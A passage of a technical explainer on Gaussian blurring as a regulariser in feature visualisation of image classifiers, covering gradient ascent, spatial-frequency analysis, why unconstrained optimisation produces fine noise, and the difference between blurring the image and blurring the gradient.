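# Gaussian blurring as a regulariser in feature visualisation, from Inceptionism and DeepDream to the present

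## What is feature visualisation, and what does a Gaussian blur do to a picture?

Feature visualisation is a way of studying an artificial neural network by making an input, usually an image, that shows what some part of the network responds to. The method typically starts from random noise and changes the pixels little by little so that the chosen part becomes more active. A patch of fur, a wheel or a recognisable gorilla may emerge, but without further constraints the picture tends to fill with fine noise. One simple remedy is to blur the picture as it develops, usually with the Gaussian blur familiar from photo editors, but this weakens edges and fine texture along with the noise.

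The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular angle. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe feature visualisation as the same search for a preferred stimulus, carried out on an artificial network. Hubel and Wiesel had to try pictures one at a time, but an experimenter with an artificial network can use calculus to work out how to change a picture so that a neuron responds more strongly.

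### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Researchers developed most of these methods on convolutional networks, image classifiers that pass this grid through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small block of weights called a filter slides across the grid. At each position the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and typically replaces a negative total with zero. The calculation at each position is a unit, and its result is the unit's activation. The units that share a filter make up a channel, which is in effect a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Pooling layers shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. Filters in later layers work on the maps from earlier ones, so their units can respond to combinations of simpler patterns.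 The first layers respond to edges, later ones to corners, and still later ones to eyes or wheels.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) used a network nearly identical to AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012 with 60 million weights. Its input was 227 × 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers. The fifth convolutional layer had 256 channels, each a map of 13 × 13 units. Channel 151 in that layer responded to human and animal faces, although the training data had no "face" category.

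Fully connected layers come after the convolutional layers, and each of their units takes input from every unit in the layer below. The last layer produces the class scores, one for each category. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually produce 1,000 scores. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts the weights until the right category tends to get the highest score.

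### One step of gradient ascent

Feature visualisation leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image. Write x for the image, all 154,587 numbers of it, and a(x) for the activation that one wants to raise. The gradient g = ∂a/∂x is a list of the same length as x. Each entry gives the rate at which the activation would change if that one number in the image went up slightly. The update is

x ← x + ηg

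where η, the step size, is a small positive number that the experimenter picks by trial.

At each step, the computer runs the image through the network and records the activation. It then works backwards from the activation to the pixels to calculate the gradient g, using backpropagation, the same procedure that supplies the gradients for training. If the entry of g for a pixel's red value is 0.3 and η is 0.1, the red value rises by 0.03. Where an entry is negative, the value falls, and where it is near zero, the value barely changes. For a small enough step, the activation rises by about η times the sum of the squared entries of g. The gradient at the new image is slightly different, so the computer recalculates it and steps again, often hundreds or thousands of times.

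For a unit in the first layer, one can predict the result without running anything. The unit's output before the cut at zero is a weighted sum of pixels, so its gradient is the same at every step: the list of weights, which is the unit's filter. Each step of ascent therefore adds a multiple of the filter to the image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed this out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, which introduced the method and named it activation maximisation. Deeper in the network, the gradient depends on the current image, so the result can't be predicted this way.

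### What to maximise

The quantity to raise, a, can be defined in several ways, and the choice affects the picture. If a is the activation of a single unit, only the part of the image that feeds into that unit changes. If a is the sum of a channel's activations over all positions, the pattern can appear anywhere or everywhere. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses the channel target for most of its images. For a whole layer, a can be the sum of the squares of all its activations. The gradient of a square with respect to an activation is proportional to that activation, so whatever the layer already responds to most strongly in the image is amplified most. DeepDream, Google's 2015 program for turning photographs into hallucinatory scenes, uses this target.

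At the output end one can raise either a class score or the probability that the softmax derives from it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, tried both and got poor pictures from the probability. Their explanation is easiest to see in the gradient. If S_c is the score of class c and P_k the probability of class k, then

∂ log P_c / ∂x = ∂S_c / ∂x − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k / ∂x

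The subtracted sum rewards changes that lower the scores of other classes. The probability of "goose" can therefore rise because the image looks less like the other classes, even if nothing in it looks like a goose. Olah and colleagues also got better images from raw scores, but they were less sure of the reason and suggested that the softmax may simply make optimisation harder.

Maximising the probability does have an advantage over maximising the raw score. Maximising the raw score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, will probably activate the "impala" unit as well, and according to Nguyen and colleagues the unintended unit can even end up more active than the intended one. The picture then doesn't show what distinguishes hartebeest. Raw scores are still the practical choice when the constraints on the image are weak, as they are with blurring.

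### Why not look through real photographs?

An alternative to gradient ascent is to run a large photo collection through the network and keep the pictures that activate a unit most. Researchers do this routinely, often keeping the top nine. But real photographs also contain things that don't affect the unit. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, Nguyen and colleagues note, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Gradient ascent can separate the two because it adds only what raises the activation. If branches don't affect the unit, the gradient doesn't favour drawing one.

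A collection of photographs can also leave out some of what a channel responds to. Yosinski and colleagues examined a fifth-layer channel that responded most strongly to dog faces. None of the nine photographs that activated it most contained flowers, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of their webcam. The synthesised images partly showed this response to flowers.

Synthesis also has a limitation, because it usually produces only one extreme example. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, whose synthesised image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they generated several different images for the unit, some had no eyes, and the common factor seemed to be fur. Real photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. Synthesis and real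 photographs therefore work better together than either does alone, and synthesis is most useful for working out which of several things in a photograph matters.

### Stripes and spatial frequency

The effect of blurring on such pictures is easier to understand if we treat an image as a sum of striped patterns. One such pattern is a set of vertical stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. If a full cycle from light to dark and back takes 16 pixels, the stripes are broad and soft. At 4 pixels they look like corduroy. At 2 pixels the columns alternate between light and dark, with values 1, −1, 1, −1, which is the finest pattern the pixel grid can represent.

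Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. Stripes with a period of L pixels have an angular frequency of ω = 2π/L radians per pixel, which is about 0.39 for a period of 16, 1.57 for a period of 4 and 3.14 for a period of 2. The Fourier transform splits any image into such stripes, with various periods, angles and strengths. Large smooth shapes contain mainly low frequencies, while sharp edges, hair, grass and fur also contain high ones.

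### The Gaussian blur

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights follow the bell curve of the normal distribution:

k(u, v) = (1 / 2πσ²) exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²)

Here u and v are the horizontal and vertical distances to the neighbour, and σ, in pixels, is the width of the bell. A larger σ spreads the average over more neighbours. MIT's textbook chapter *Blur Filters* explains that one can ignore anything beyond about 3σ, where the weight is around 1 per cent of its central value. For σ = 1, this leaves a block of 7 × 7 weights. One must then rescale the weights to sum to one, or the blur would brighten or darken the picture. Blurring along the rows and then down the columns gives the same result as the full block, with 14 multiplications per pixel instead of 49.

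A three-pixel average with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ approximates a small Gaussian blur and shows how blurring weakens fine stripes more than broad ones. The finest stripes alternate between 1 and −1, so the average at a pixel of value 1 is −¼ + ½ − ¼ = 0, and the stripes vanish. Stripes with a period of 4 pixels run 1, 0, −1, 0, so the average at the peak is ½ and they keep half their contrast. With a period of 16 pixels, the neighbours of a peak are nearly equal to it, and the stripes keep 96 per cent of their contrast.

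The true Gaussian behaves in a similar way, and its effect on stripes has a neat formula. Averaging cos(ωx) with symmetric weights gives cos(ωx) again, multiplied by a constant, because the sine terms on the left and right cancel. That constant is the average of cos(ωu) under the bell curve, which works out as

H(ω) = exp(−σ²ω² / 2)

H is the blur's frequency response, the fraction of their contrast that stripes of frequency ω retain. It equals 1 at ω = 0, so flat areas stay as they were, and it falls steadily from there. The angle of the stripes makes no difference. The formula gives these values:

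| Period of the stripes | ω | H at σ = 0.5 | H at σ = 1 | H at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 4 pixels | 1.57 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.007 |
| 2 pixels | 3.14 | 0.29 | 0.007 | less than 0.00000001 |

A blur of width σ = 1 pixel nearly erases the finest stripes and hardly changes broad ones, which makes it useful against fine noise. As a rule of thumb, stripes lose half their contrast when their period is about 5.3σ. For any given σ, the loss depends only on the period, so noise and a cat's whiskers that both have a period of 4 pixels lose the same fraction of their contrast.

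Two Gaussian blurs of widths σ₁ and σ₂, applied one after the other, are equivalent to a single blur of width √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Four blurs of width 1 therefore have the same effect as one blur of width 2. A blur that seems negligible on its own may have a noticeable effect when it is repeated over hundreds of steps.

The formula is exact only for a continuous bell curve. On a pixel grid, the simplest method is to sample the curve at whole-pixel distances, which is a crude approximation for small σ. At σ = 0.5, the sampled weights leave the finest stripes with 57 per cent of their contrast, about double the 29 per cent in the table. At σ = 1, they also leave about double the formula's 0.7 per cent, but both amounts are negligible. *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (2023) compares this sampled kernel with one that integrates the curve over the area of each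 pixel. The integrated kernel is more accurate at small widths but has an offset in its effective width. A third kernel, derived specifically for the grid, has the best theoretical properties. These differences have a modest practical effect on feature visualisation, as two programs that both blur with σ = 0.5 may remove different amounts of noise.

### Regularisers, from none to real photographs

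Blurring during the ascent is one example of a regulariser, which is any penalty, filter or constraint that steers the optimisation towards more natural images. A penalty changes the quantity to maximise from a(x) to a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is large for images one would like to avoid. A filter leaves the target as it is and tidies the image between gradient steps. Sometimes these come to the same thing. With the penalty R(x) = λ‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, the gradient step becomes

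x ← (1 − 2ηλ)x + ηg

and this just shrinks every pixel value slightly before adding the usual update. Yosinski and colleagues preferred to work with filters because they are more general. One of theirs set the faintest pixels to zero, an operation that need not correspond to any penalty at all.

Olah and colleagues arrange the options from the weakest regularisation to the strongest. With no regulariser, the ascent finds images that excite the network strongly but that a person can't recognise. At the other extreme, the search admits only real images from a dataset, so the bird again appears with its branch. In between, in order of strength, are methods that suppress high frequencies (including blurring), methods that require an image to still excite the network after a small shift or rotation, and methods that use a second model trained to produce realistic pictures. Stronger regularisers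 make the image easier to read but raise the risk that something in it came from the regulariser.

The earliest work restrained the image only weakly. Erhan and colleagues studied small networks trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. After every step they rescaled the image so that its norm ‖x‖ matched the average in the training data. They were surprised that, for most units, nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. With 20 × 20 pixel patches the patterns no longer agreed, and they doubted that the method would carry over easily to larger images. Four years later Simonyan and colleagues applied it to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They started from a zero image and maximised a class score minus λ‖x‖². Parts of the objects were discernible in the resulting pictures, often several times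 over. Both restraints limit the overall strength of the image. Since ‖x‖² counts the energy of every stripe equally, whatever its period, neither restraint suppresses fine noise more than broad shapes.

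## Why does optimising an image without constraints fill it with fine noise?

When gradient ascent runs on a classifier without a regulariser, the activation rises, but the image fills with coloured static and fine repeating patterns. Carefully tuning the step size doesn't prevent this. According to *Feature Visualization*, some of what the unit detects tends to appear if the ascent runs long enough, but the fine patterns still dominate. Yosinski and colleagues called such images collections of "hacks", among which they listed the fine patterns, extreme pixel values, and copies of a common motif with no overall structure.

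### High scores for static

An image can excite a network very strongly without containing much of what the network is meant to detect. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed this without using gradients in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Their evolutionary algorithm started from random images, changed some of the pixel values at random, and kept a changed image if a version of AlexNet gave it a higher probability for some class. After 20,000 generations, it had produced images of static that the network assigned to 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with at least 99 per cent confidence. It failed for many other classes, and the median confidence was about 22 per cent.

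The researchers also tried a second image encoding, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. With this encoding, median confidence reached 88 per cent after 5,000 generations, similar to that for natural photographs. People would not have recognised these images either, although some contained a detail associated with the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

Unrecognisable images can therefore score highly without being produced by gradient ascent. But they don't have to consist of fine noise, since the repeating patterns did much better than the static. We need a further explanation for why fine noise is so common in activation maximisation, and the gradient is the obvious place to look for one.

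### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. The network might label a photograph of a lion "library", for instance. One way to make one is to start from the photograph and step along the gradient of the wrong class's score. This is activation maximisation with a different starting point and a much tighter limit on the total change.

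Such small changes can have a large effect because networks behave almost linearly over short distances, an explanation that Yosinski and colleagues took from earlier research. If δ is a small change to the image, then

a(x + δ) ≈ a(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

where the sum runs over all the numbers in the image. Suppose we change every number by the same small amount ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. The activation then rises by about ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. For an image of 154,587 numbers whose gradient entries have an average size of 0.0001 per brightness level, a change of one level everywhere raises the score by about 15, even though no single pixel makes a noticeable difference.

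Nothing in this sum requires neighbouring pixels to change together. If the gradient alternates in sign from one pixel to the next, so does the most effective change, and the result looks like noise. *Feature Visualization* even describes images optimised without regularisation as adversarial examples. The comparison explains how noise can be so effective, but not why the gradient varies so quickly from pixel to pixel.

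### Weights that compensate for faint detail

In a supplement to their paper, Yosinski and colleagues offered an explanation based on the statistics of photographs. Natural images contain much more energy at low spatial frequencies than at high ones, so a filter for broad edges usually has more to respond to than a filter for fine edges. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, about 17 times the average of 5.4 for the five with the highest frequencies. These averages covered the ImageNet validation images, all positions in each image and four separately trained networks.

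A unit in the second layer combines the outputs of these filters. To use both broad and fine edges, it may need much larger weights for the fine ones. If a unit has one input of each kind, and both should contribute equally on a typical photograph, then a weight of 1 for the broad edges requires a weight of about 17 for the fine edges, since 17 × 5.4 is roughly 90.

Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient reaching the fine filter is 17 times as large as the one reaching the broad filter. Each step of ascent therefore adds correspondingly more of the fine pattern to the image. In a photograph, the large weight makes up for a faint signal. But nothing keeps the fine signal faint during activation maximisation, so the network amplifies detail that is already strong.

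A network that is sensitive to one fine pattern is likely to be sensitive to a whole band of patterns with similar frequencies, because small filters can't easily single out one frequency. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) describes an experiment that trained layers with 3 × 3 filters, applied to 32 × 32 pixel images, to respond as strongly as possible to a single pattern of stripes. The layers responded similarly to stripes of similar frequency.

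Yosinski and colleagues called their account "only one tentative explanation". It assumes that a filter's average activation is representative of how the filter behaves, which they had found true of most units. They also inferred the larger weights from the activations, and the supplement gives no measurements of the weights. If the account is right, the same bias could operate in later layers, where it would exaggerate rare features as well as fine edges.

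### The checkerboard in the gradient

Another explanation involves how networks shrink their maps. A convolutional layer can move its filter by more than one pixel at a time, and the size of this step is called the stride. A stride of 2 makes the output map about half as wide and half as high as the input.

Consider a row of pixels and a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time. The first window covers pixels 1, 2 and 3, the next covers 3, 4 and 5, and the one after that covers 5, 6 and 7. Away from the ends of the row, every odd-numbered pixel lies in two windows and every even-numbered pixel in only one. If all the weights are 1 and we want to raise the sum of the outputs, the gradient along the row is

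2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, …

This is a constant 1.5 plus 0.5 times the alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1. So the layer has added the finest possible stripes, at a third of the strength of the constant part, although nothing in the image or the target requires them.

In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical counts of overlapping windows multiply. Some rows of the gradient run 4, 2, 4, 2 and the rows between them run 2, 1, 2, 1, so a pixel can have four times the influence of its diagonal neighbour. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced checkerboards in computer-generated images to this kind of uneven overlap, and pointed out that backpropagation through a convolutional layer performs the same operation. Because the windows stay in the same places, gradient ascent can add the pattern to the same pixels at every step.

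The weights of a real filter differ, which can produce a pattern even where the windows don't overlap. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with a stride of 2 and weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1. Every pixel lies in exactly one window, but a quarter of them receive a gradient of −1 and the rest receive 1. A 1 × 1 filter with a stride of 2 is more extreme, because it skips three quarters of the pixels and passes them no gradient. Two widely used classifiers, ResNet34 and ResNet50, contain such layers (*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, 2023).

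Several layers of this kind produce patterns at several scales, not only the finest stripes. If neighbouring positions alternate in a map half the size of the image, the pattern has a period of 4 pixels in the image. Halving the map again makes the period 8 pixels.

Max-pooling has a less regular effect. If a block of four values contains 3, 7, 1 and 4, the layer passes on the 7, so only that position receives gradient. In the next block, the largest value may be in a different corner. Average pooling would give each of the four positions a quarter of the gradient. Odena and colleagues attributed the more irregular part of the noise in DeepDream images to max-pooling.

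They also had some direct evidence that strides matter. In a generative adversarial network, one network learns to make images by following gradients from a second network, which is trained to tell them from real ones. When the second network's first layer had a stride of 2, the images showed strong artefacts that repeated every 2 pixels. With an ordinary convolution in that layer, the artefacts were very mild. *Feature Visualization* later called strides and pooling an important part of the cause of the noise, but said that the cause was not fully understood.

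### Measuring the frequencies

The most direct test of the two explanations comes from research on attribution, the task of identifying which pixels of a photograph influenced a network's output. The simplest attribution method, saliency, takes the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. Activation maximisation uses the same gradient to update the image, so measurements of the gradient's frequency content apply to both methods.

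Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, took the Fourier transform of such maps and averaged the strengths over 1,000 images and all stripe angles. They then fitted a straight line to the resulting curve of strength against frequency. The steeper the line's downward slope, the less fine detail the maps contain. Gradient-based maps had more high-frequency content than maps from methods that only alter the image and observe the output.

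To find where the high-frequency content came from, they followed the gradient backwards through a ResNet50, from the output towards the pixels. It jumped at each max-pooling step between blocks of layers and stayed fairly stable within the blocks. An untrained ResNet50 with random weights showed a similar pattern. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling markedly reduced the high-frequency content, though some remained at the very highest frequencies.

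VGG16, an older classifier with a simpler structure, gave much the same result. In its max-pooling layers, a stride of 1 introduced less fine detail than a stride of 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little further difference.

These results favour the downsampling explanation. Weights that compensate for the statistics of photographs have to be learned, so they can't explain fine noise in a network that hasn't been trained on photographs. In VGG16, the trained network's gradients even had slightly less high-frequency content than the untrained network's, whereas compensation should have produced more. Learned weights may still contribute in some networks. Unlike Yosinski and colleagues, Muzellec and colleagues didn't measure individual edge filters. They also computed gradients from photographs, whereas activation maximisation usually starts from noise.

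Muzellec and colleagues then removed the high frequencies from the gradient, choosing a separate cut-off for each network and method. They scored the resulting saliency maps by faithfulness, which is high if restoring the pixels that the map ranks highest quickly raises the network's confidence, and deleting them quickly lowers it. On 1,280 photographs not used to choose the cut-off, filtering raised the faithfulness of ResNet50's maps from 0.18 to 0.28. For a vision transformer, a type of network without max-pooling, the score barely changed, from 0.09 to 0.10. A second measure of whether the maps identify influential pixels also barely changed for ResNet50, from 0.40 to 0.39. They argued that this measure is biased towards fine patterns, since random maps with high frequencies scored 0.31 on it and random maps with low frequencies only 0.14.

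The filtered gradient also predicted the effect of small changes to a photograph almost as well as the full gradient did, and they concluded that the high frequencies were uninformative. Those frequencies can still dominate an image synthesised by gradient ascent. The sum of the squared entries of g determines how much each small step raises the activation, and it splits exactly into contributions from the different spatial frequencies. If fine stripes hold 60 per cent of the gradient's energy, then 60 per cent of the expected rise comes from drawing fine stripes.

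### How much of the noise comes from downsampling?

Herdt and colleagues tried to remove the effect of strided convolutions from existing networks. In one approach, they replaced each strided layer after the first with two ordinary convolutions separated by a smooth resizing step, and trained these to reproduce the original layer's output. ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.15 to 76.05 per cent, so the network can work without the strides that cause the checkerboard pattern.

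They measured the remaining roughness by total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values. Across four networks, the replacement layers reduced the total variation of the gradient by 12.6 per cent on average. A simpler method, which averages four copies of each strided layer's gradient shifted by up to one pixel in each direction, reduced it by 19.5 per cent. Most of the variation remained, though some of it comes from genuine edges rather than noise. These measurements were taken at hidden layers, and the gradient at the pixels may behave differently.

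One of the four networks was a ResNet50 trained to withstand adversarial examples. The replacement layers reduced its total variation by 14.1 per cent, compared with 8.2 per cent for the ordinary ResNet50, so resistance to adversarial examples evidently doesn't remove the checkerboard. Odena and colleagues had suggested that uneven gradients might make adversarial examples worse, but they hadn't tested the idea.

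ReLU, the rule that replaces negative totals with zero, may be another source of fine detail. It has a sharp corner at zero, so a unit's contribution to the gradient can switch on or off abruptly. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks that differed only in how far they rounded off this corner. On a small subset of ImageNet, rounding the corner cut the gradient's average spatial frequency, weighted by power, from 0.390 to 0.202 in the paper's units. Since the networks had the same layers, downsampling alone can't explain the difference.

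Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training to keep them in a steady range, also strongly increased the high-frequency content in most of the tests. Among pretrained ImageNet networks, a vision transformer had a lower average frequency than ResNet50, at 0.222 against 0.263. The corner in ReLU doesn't seem to explain the gap, because vision transformers trained with ReLU had a slightly lower average than those trained with a smoother alternative, at 0.239 against 0.248.

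Some of the gradient's high frequencies may be detail that the network uses to recognise objects, rather than a side effect of the architecture. Mehrpanah and colleagues normally stopped training at a fixed accuracy to make the comparison fair. When they let training continue, the networks with the most rounded corners ended up less accurate. They attributed this to those networks' reduced ability to learn from high frequencies, although ReLU networks also benefit from better-established ways of setting the initial weights.

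## What is the difference between blurring the image and blurring the gradient?

The fine noise enters the picture through the gradient, so there are two natural places to remove it. One can blur the whole picture after each step of ascent, or blur only the update before adding it to the picture. Image blurring uses the rule

x ← blur(x + ηg)

and gradient blurring uses

x ← x + η · blur(g)

A blur is a weighted average, so blurring a sum gives the same result as blurring each part and adding the results. The image-blurring rule is therefore equivalent to x ← blur(x) + η · blur(g). Both rules blur the gradient in the same way, and the only difference is that image blurring also blurs the existing image again at every step.

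This difference builds up over a run. With image blurring at σ = 1 pixel, a contribution from 24 steps ago has been blurred 25 times, counting the blur in its own step, which is equivalent to a single blur with σ = 5 pixels. Fine detail survives only if later gradients keep adding it back. With gradient blurring, each contribution is blurred only once, however old it is.

The two methods also affect the starting image differently. Suppose the ascent starts from random noise with a standard deviation of 8 brightness levels. Blurring the image once with a width of 1 reduces this to about 2.3 levels, and blurring it a hundred times reduces it to about 0.2. Blurring the gradient leaves the starting noise in the image unless the gradient happens to cancel it.

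Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) made the same comparison in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* by writing out both rules over many steps. They called image blurring "elastic" and gradient blurring "fluid", names borrowed from medical imaging, where similar rules help to align scans. Their formula wrongly gives n blurs of width σ a combined width of nσ. Variances add, so the combined width is √n·σ, and a hundred blurs of width 1 equal one blur of width 10, not 100. Their conclusion that gradient blurring gives less smooth pictures still holds.

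### How Yosinski and colleagues set the blur

The best-documented use of image blurring is by Yosinski and colleagues, who made it one of four filters they could apply between gradient steps. The second was decay, which shrinks all the values by a fixed fraction. The third sets the faintest pixels to zero, and the fourth does the same to the pixels that contribute least to the activation. Each pixel's contribution is estimated by multiplying its values by their gradients and adding the results across the three colours.

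The blur had two settings, its width and the number of steps between blurs. The interval was there to save time, because blurring took more computation than the other filters. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of all the settings, looked through the resulting images, and kept four combinations that complemented each other:

| Decay per step | Blur width σ | Steps between blurs | Faintest pixels removed | Least influential pixels removed |
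|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 4 | 50% | none |
| 0.3 | no blur | no blur | 20% | none |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | none | none |
| none | 0.5 | 4 | none | 90% |

The researchers judged the third combination the best single choice and used it for most of their class images and all their images of hidden layers. Its pictures tend to show low-frequency patterns, while those from the second combination, the only one without a blur, tend to show high-frequency patterns. The researchers often found it more informative to look at all four styles together. They chose the settings by eye, so the search doesn't establish that σ = 1.0 is optimal by any measure.

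A blur with σ = 1 every four steps is roughly equivalent to a blur with σ = 0.5 at every step, because four variances of 0.25 add up to 1. Yosinski and colleagues relied on this argument and expected it to hold approximately even though the image changes between blurs. It holds well for broad stripes, but for the finest ones it depends on when the run stops. Suppose each step adds the same amount of a 2-pixel stripe pattern. With σ = 0.5 at every step, the pattern settles at 0.41 times that amount. With σ = 1 every fourth step, it reaches 4.03 times that amount just before each blur and drops to 0.03 times just after. A run that ends just before a blur therefore leaves visibly more fine noise than one that ends just after.

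### Image blurring as a penalty

According to *Feature Visualization*, blurring the image at each step is equivalent to adding a penalty that depends on spatial frequency. We can derive this penalty by following a single pattern of stripes. Let X be the strength of the stripes of frequency ω in the image, and G their strength in the gradient. The blur multiplies them by H = exp(−σ²ω²/2), so one step of image blurring gives

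X_new = H · (X + ηG)

Dividing both sides by H and rearranging turns this into

X_new = X + η(G − w·X_new), with w = (exp(σ²ω²/2) − 1) / η

The term G comes from the activation, and w·X_new is the slope of the quadratic penalty ½w·X². So image blurring is gradient ascent on the activation minus the sum of this penalty over all frequencies. The weight w is zero for a uniform colour and rises steeply as the stripes get finer.

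Blurring the image differs from ordinary gradient ascent only in taking the penalty's slope at the new image instead of the old one. This is called an implicit step. At σ = 1, the product ηw is 138 for the finest stripes. An ordinary step on the same penalty would multiply those stripes by 1 − 138 = −137, and they would grow uncontrollably within a few steps. The blur multiplies them by 0.007 instead, so it can impose a very strong penalty without becoming unstable.

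If the gradient were constant, the stripes would grow until the penalty balanced it. Setting G = w·X gives a final strength of

X = ηG · H / (1 − H)

The next table gives this final strength as a multiple of ηG, the amount one unblurred step adds. It also compares the exact penalty with a simpler one, discussed below.

| Period of the stripes | ηw for the blur, σ = 1 | ηw for the simpler penalty | Final strength, in units of ηG |
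|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.080 | 0.077 | 12.5 |
| 4 pixels | 2.43 | 1.23 | 0.41 |
| 2 pixels | 138 | 4.93 | 0.007 |

Broad stripes can build up to more than twelve times what a single step contributes, while stripes with a period of 4 pixels stay below half of one step's contribution however long the ascent runs.

The simpler penalty in the table is the squared difference between neighbouring pixels, summed over the image. Baust and colleagues describe blurring the image as a convenient and stable way of applying it. This is accurate for broad stripes, since exp(σ²ω²/2) − 1 is close to σ²ω²/2 when σω is small. But for the finest stripes at σ = 1, the blur acts like a penalty 28 times as heavy as the simpler one. Replacing the blur with the simpler penalty, set to match it on broad shapes, will therefore produce a picture with noticeably more fine detail and noise.

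A penalty can also be read as an assumption about which images are plausible. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues interpret decay as the assumption that pixel values follow a bell curve around the average image, and they count blurring among the "hand-designed priors". In the prior given by the formula for w, the strength of each stripe pattern is a random quantity with variance 1/w, which for broad stripes is close to 2η/(σ²ω²). Doubling the frequency then divides the expected energy by four. Photographs follow roughly the same rule, so the prior is quite realistic at large scales. At small scales it allows for far less detail than photographs contain, so blurring degrades genuine edges.

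### Colour and step size

The penalty has no effect on the average colour, for which w is 0, so a constant gradient would shift the overall brightness or tint further at every step without limit. Image blurring therefore has to be combined with another constraint.

The only other constraint in Yosinski and colleagues' preferred settings was the decay of 0.0001 per step, which is very weak. After 1,000 steps under a constant gradient, the average colour would have shifted by 952 times ηG, compared with 1,000 times without decay. Clipping the pixel values to the valid range of 0 to 255 limits the shift more firmly. The notebook *deepdraw mixing classes*, by the programmer Audun Øygard, does this after adding the gradient and before blurring. It also divides the gradient by its average absolute value, so that each step changes the pixel values by an average of 6 brightness levels in the earlier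 stages and 3 in the later ones.

Halving the step size η while keeping the same blur doubles the weight of the penalty relative to the activation, because w contains a division by η. The blur still removes the same fraction of the stripes at each step, but the gradient puts back only half as much. One therefore can't expect smaller steps to produce the same picture more slowly.

In the supplement to *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen and colleagues compared two sets of images made with decay and blurring, the second with a lower step size and a slightly stronger blur. Many classes in the second set never reached 99 per cent probability, although some of the images were clearer. They pointed out that decay and blurring don't depend on the step size, so lowering it gives the regularisation far more influence. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step size, because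 they also changed the blur, but the direction of the change agrees with the formula.

### Writing the blur into the objective

Lucid, the open-source library that accompanies *Feature Visualization*, implements blurring as a penalty. Users add a term called "blur_input_each_step" to the objective with a negative weight. In an example that reproduces the article's images, the weight is −1, and the objective also penalises total variation and the absolute size of the pixel values.

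A blur can be expressed this way without calculating any frequencies. Make a blurred copy b of the current image, and penalise half the squared distance between the two, ½‖x − b‖². If we treat b as a fixed set of numbers when taking the gradient, the slope is simply x − b. A step of size k against this slope gives

x − k(x − b) = (1 − k)x + k·b

With k = 1, the step replaces the image with its blurred copy, and with a smaller k it mixes the two. Holding b fixed is important because a gradient that also accounted for how b changes with x would contain (1 − H)² instead of 1 − H at each frequency. For stripes with a period of 16 pixels and σ = 1, that would make the penalty about 13 times weaker.

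Combining the full blur with an ordinary step on the activation gives

x ← blur(x) + ηg

which is not quite image blurring as defined above, because the latest gradient goes in unblurred. The same rule appears in the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, who refer to Yosinski's paper for it, although that paper blurs after adding the gradient. The order makes little difference to broad shapes. Under a constant gradient and σ = 1, stripes with a period of 16 pixels settle at 13.5 times ηG instead of 12.5. But the finest stripes settle at 1.007 instead of 0.007, since the picture always contains one fresh, unsmoothed update. Blurring once more at the end removes it.

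The match between penalty and blur also depends on the optimiser, and is exact for plain gradient steps of the right size. Olah and colleagues made most of their images with Adam, which rescales each part of the update according to the size of its recent gradients. Under Adam, the penalty still discourages roughness, but the resulting step is no longer a blur.

### What gradient blurring does instead

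Gradient blurring has no term that pulls the existing picture towards smoothness. For stripes of frequency ω, one step gives

X_new = X + H·ηG

If the gradient is constant and the stripes start at zero, their strength after T steps is T·H·ηG. With σ = 1 and T = 100, this is 92.6ηG for a period of 16 pixels, 29.1ηG for a period of 4 and 0.72ηG for a period of 2. Without blur, all three would be 100ηG.

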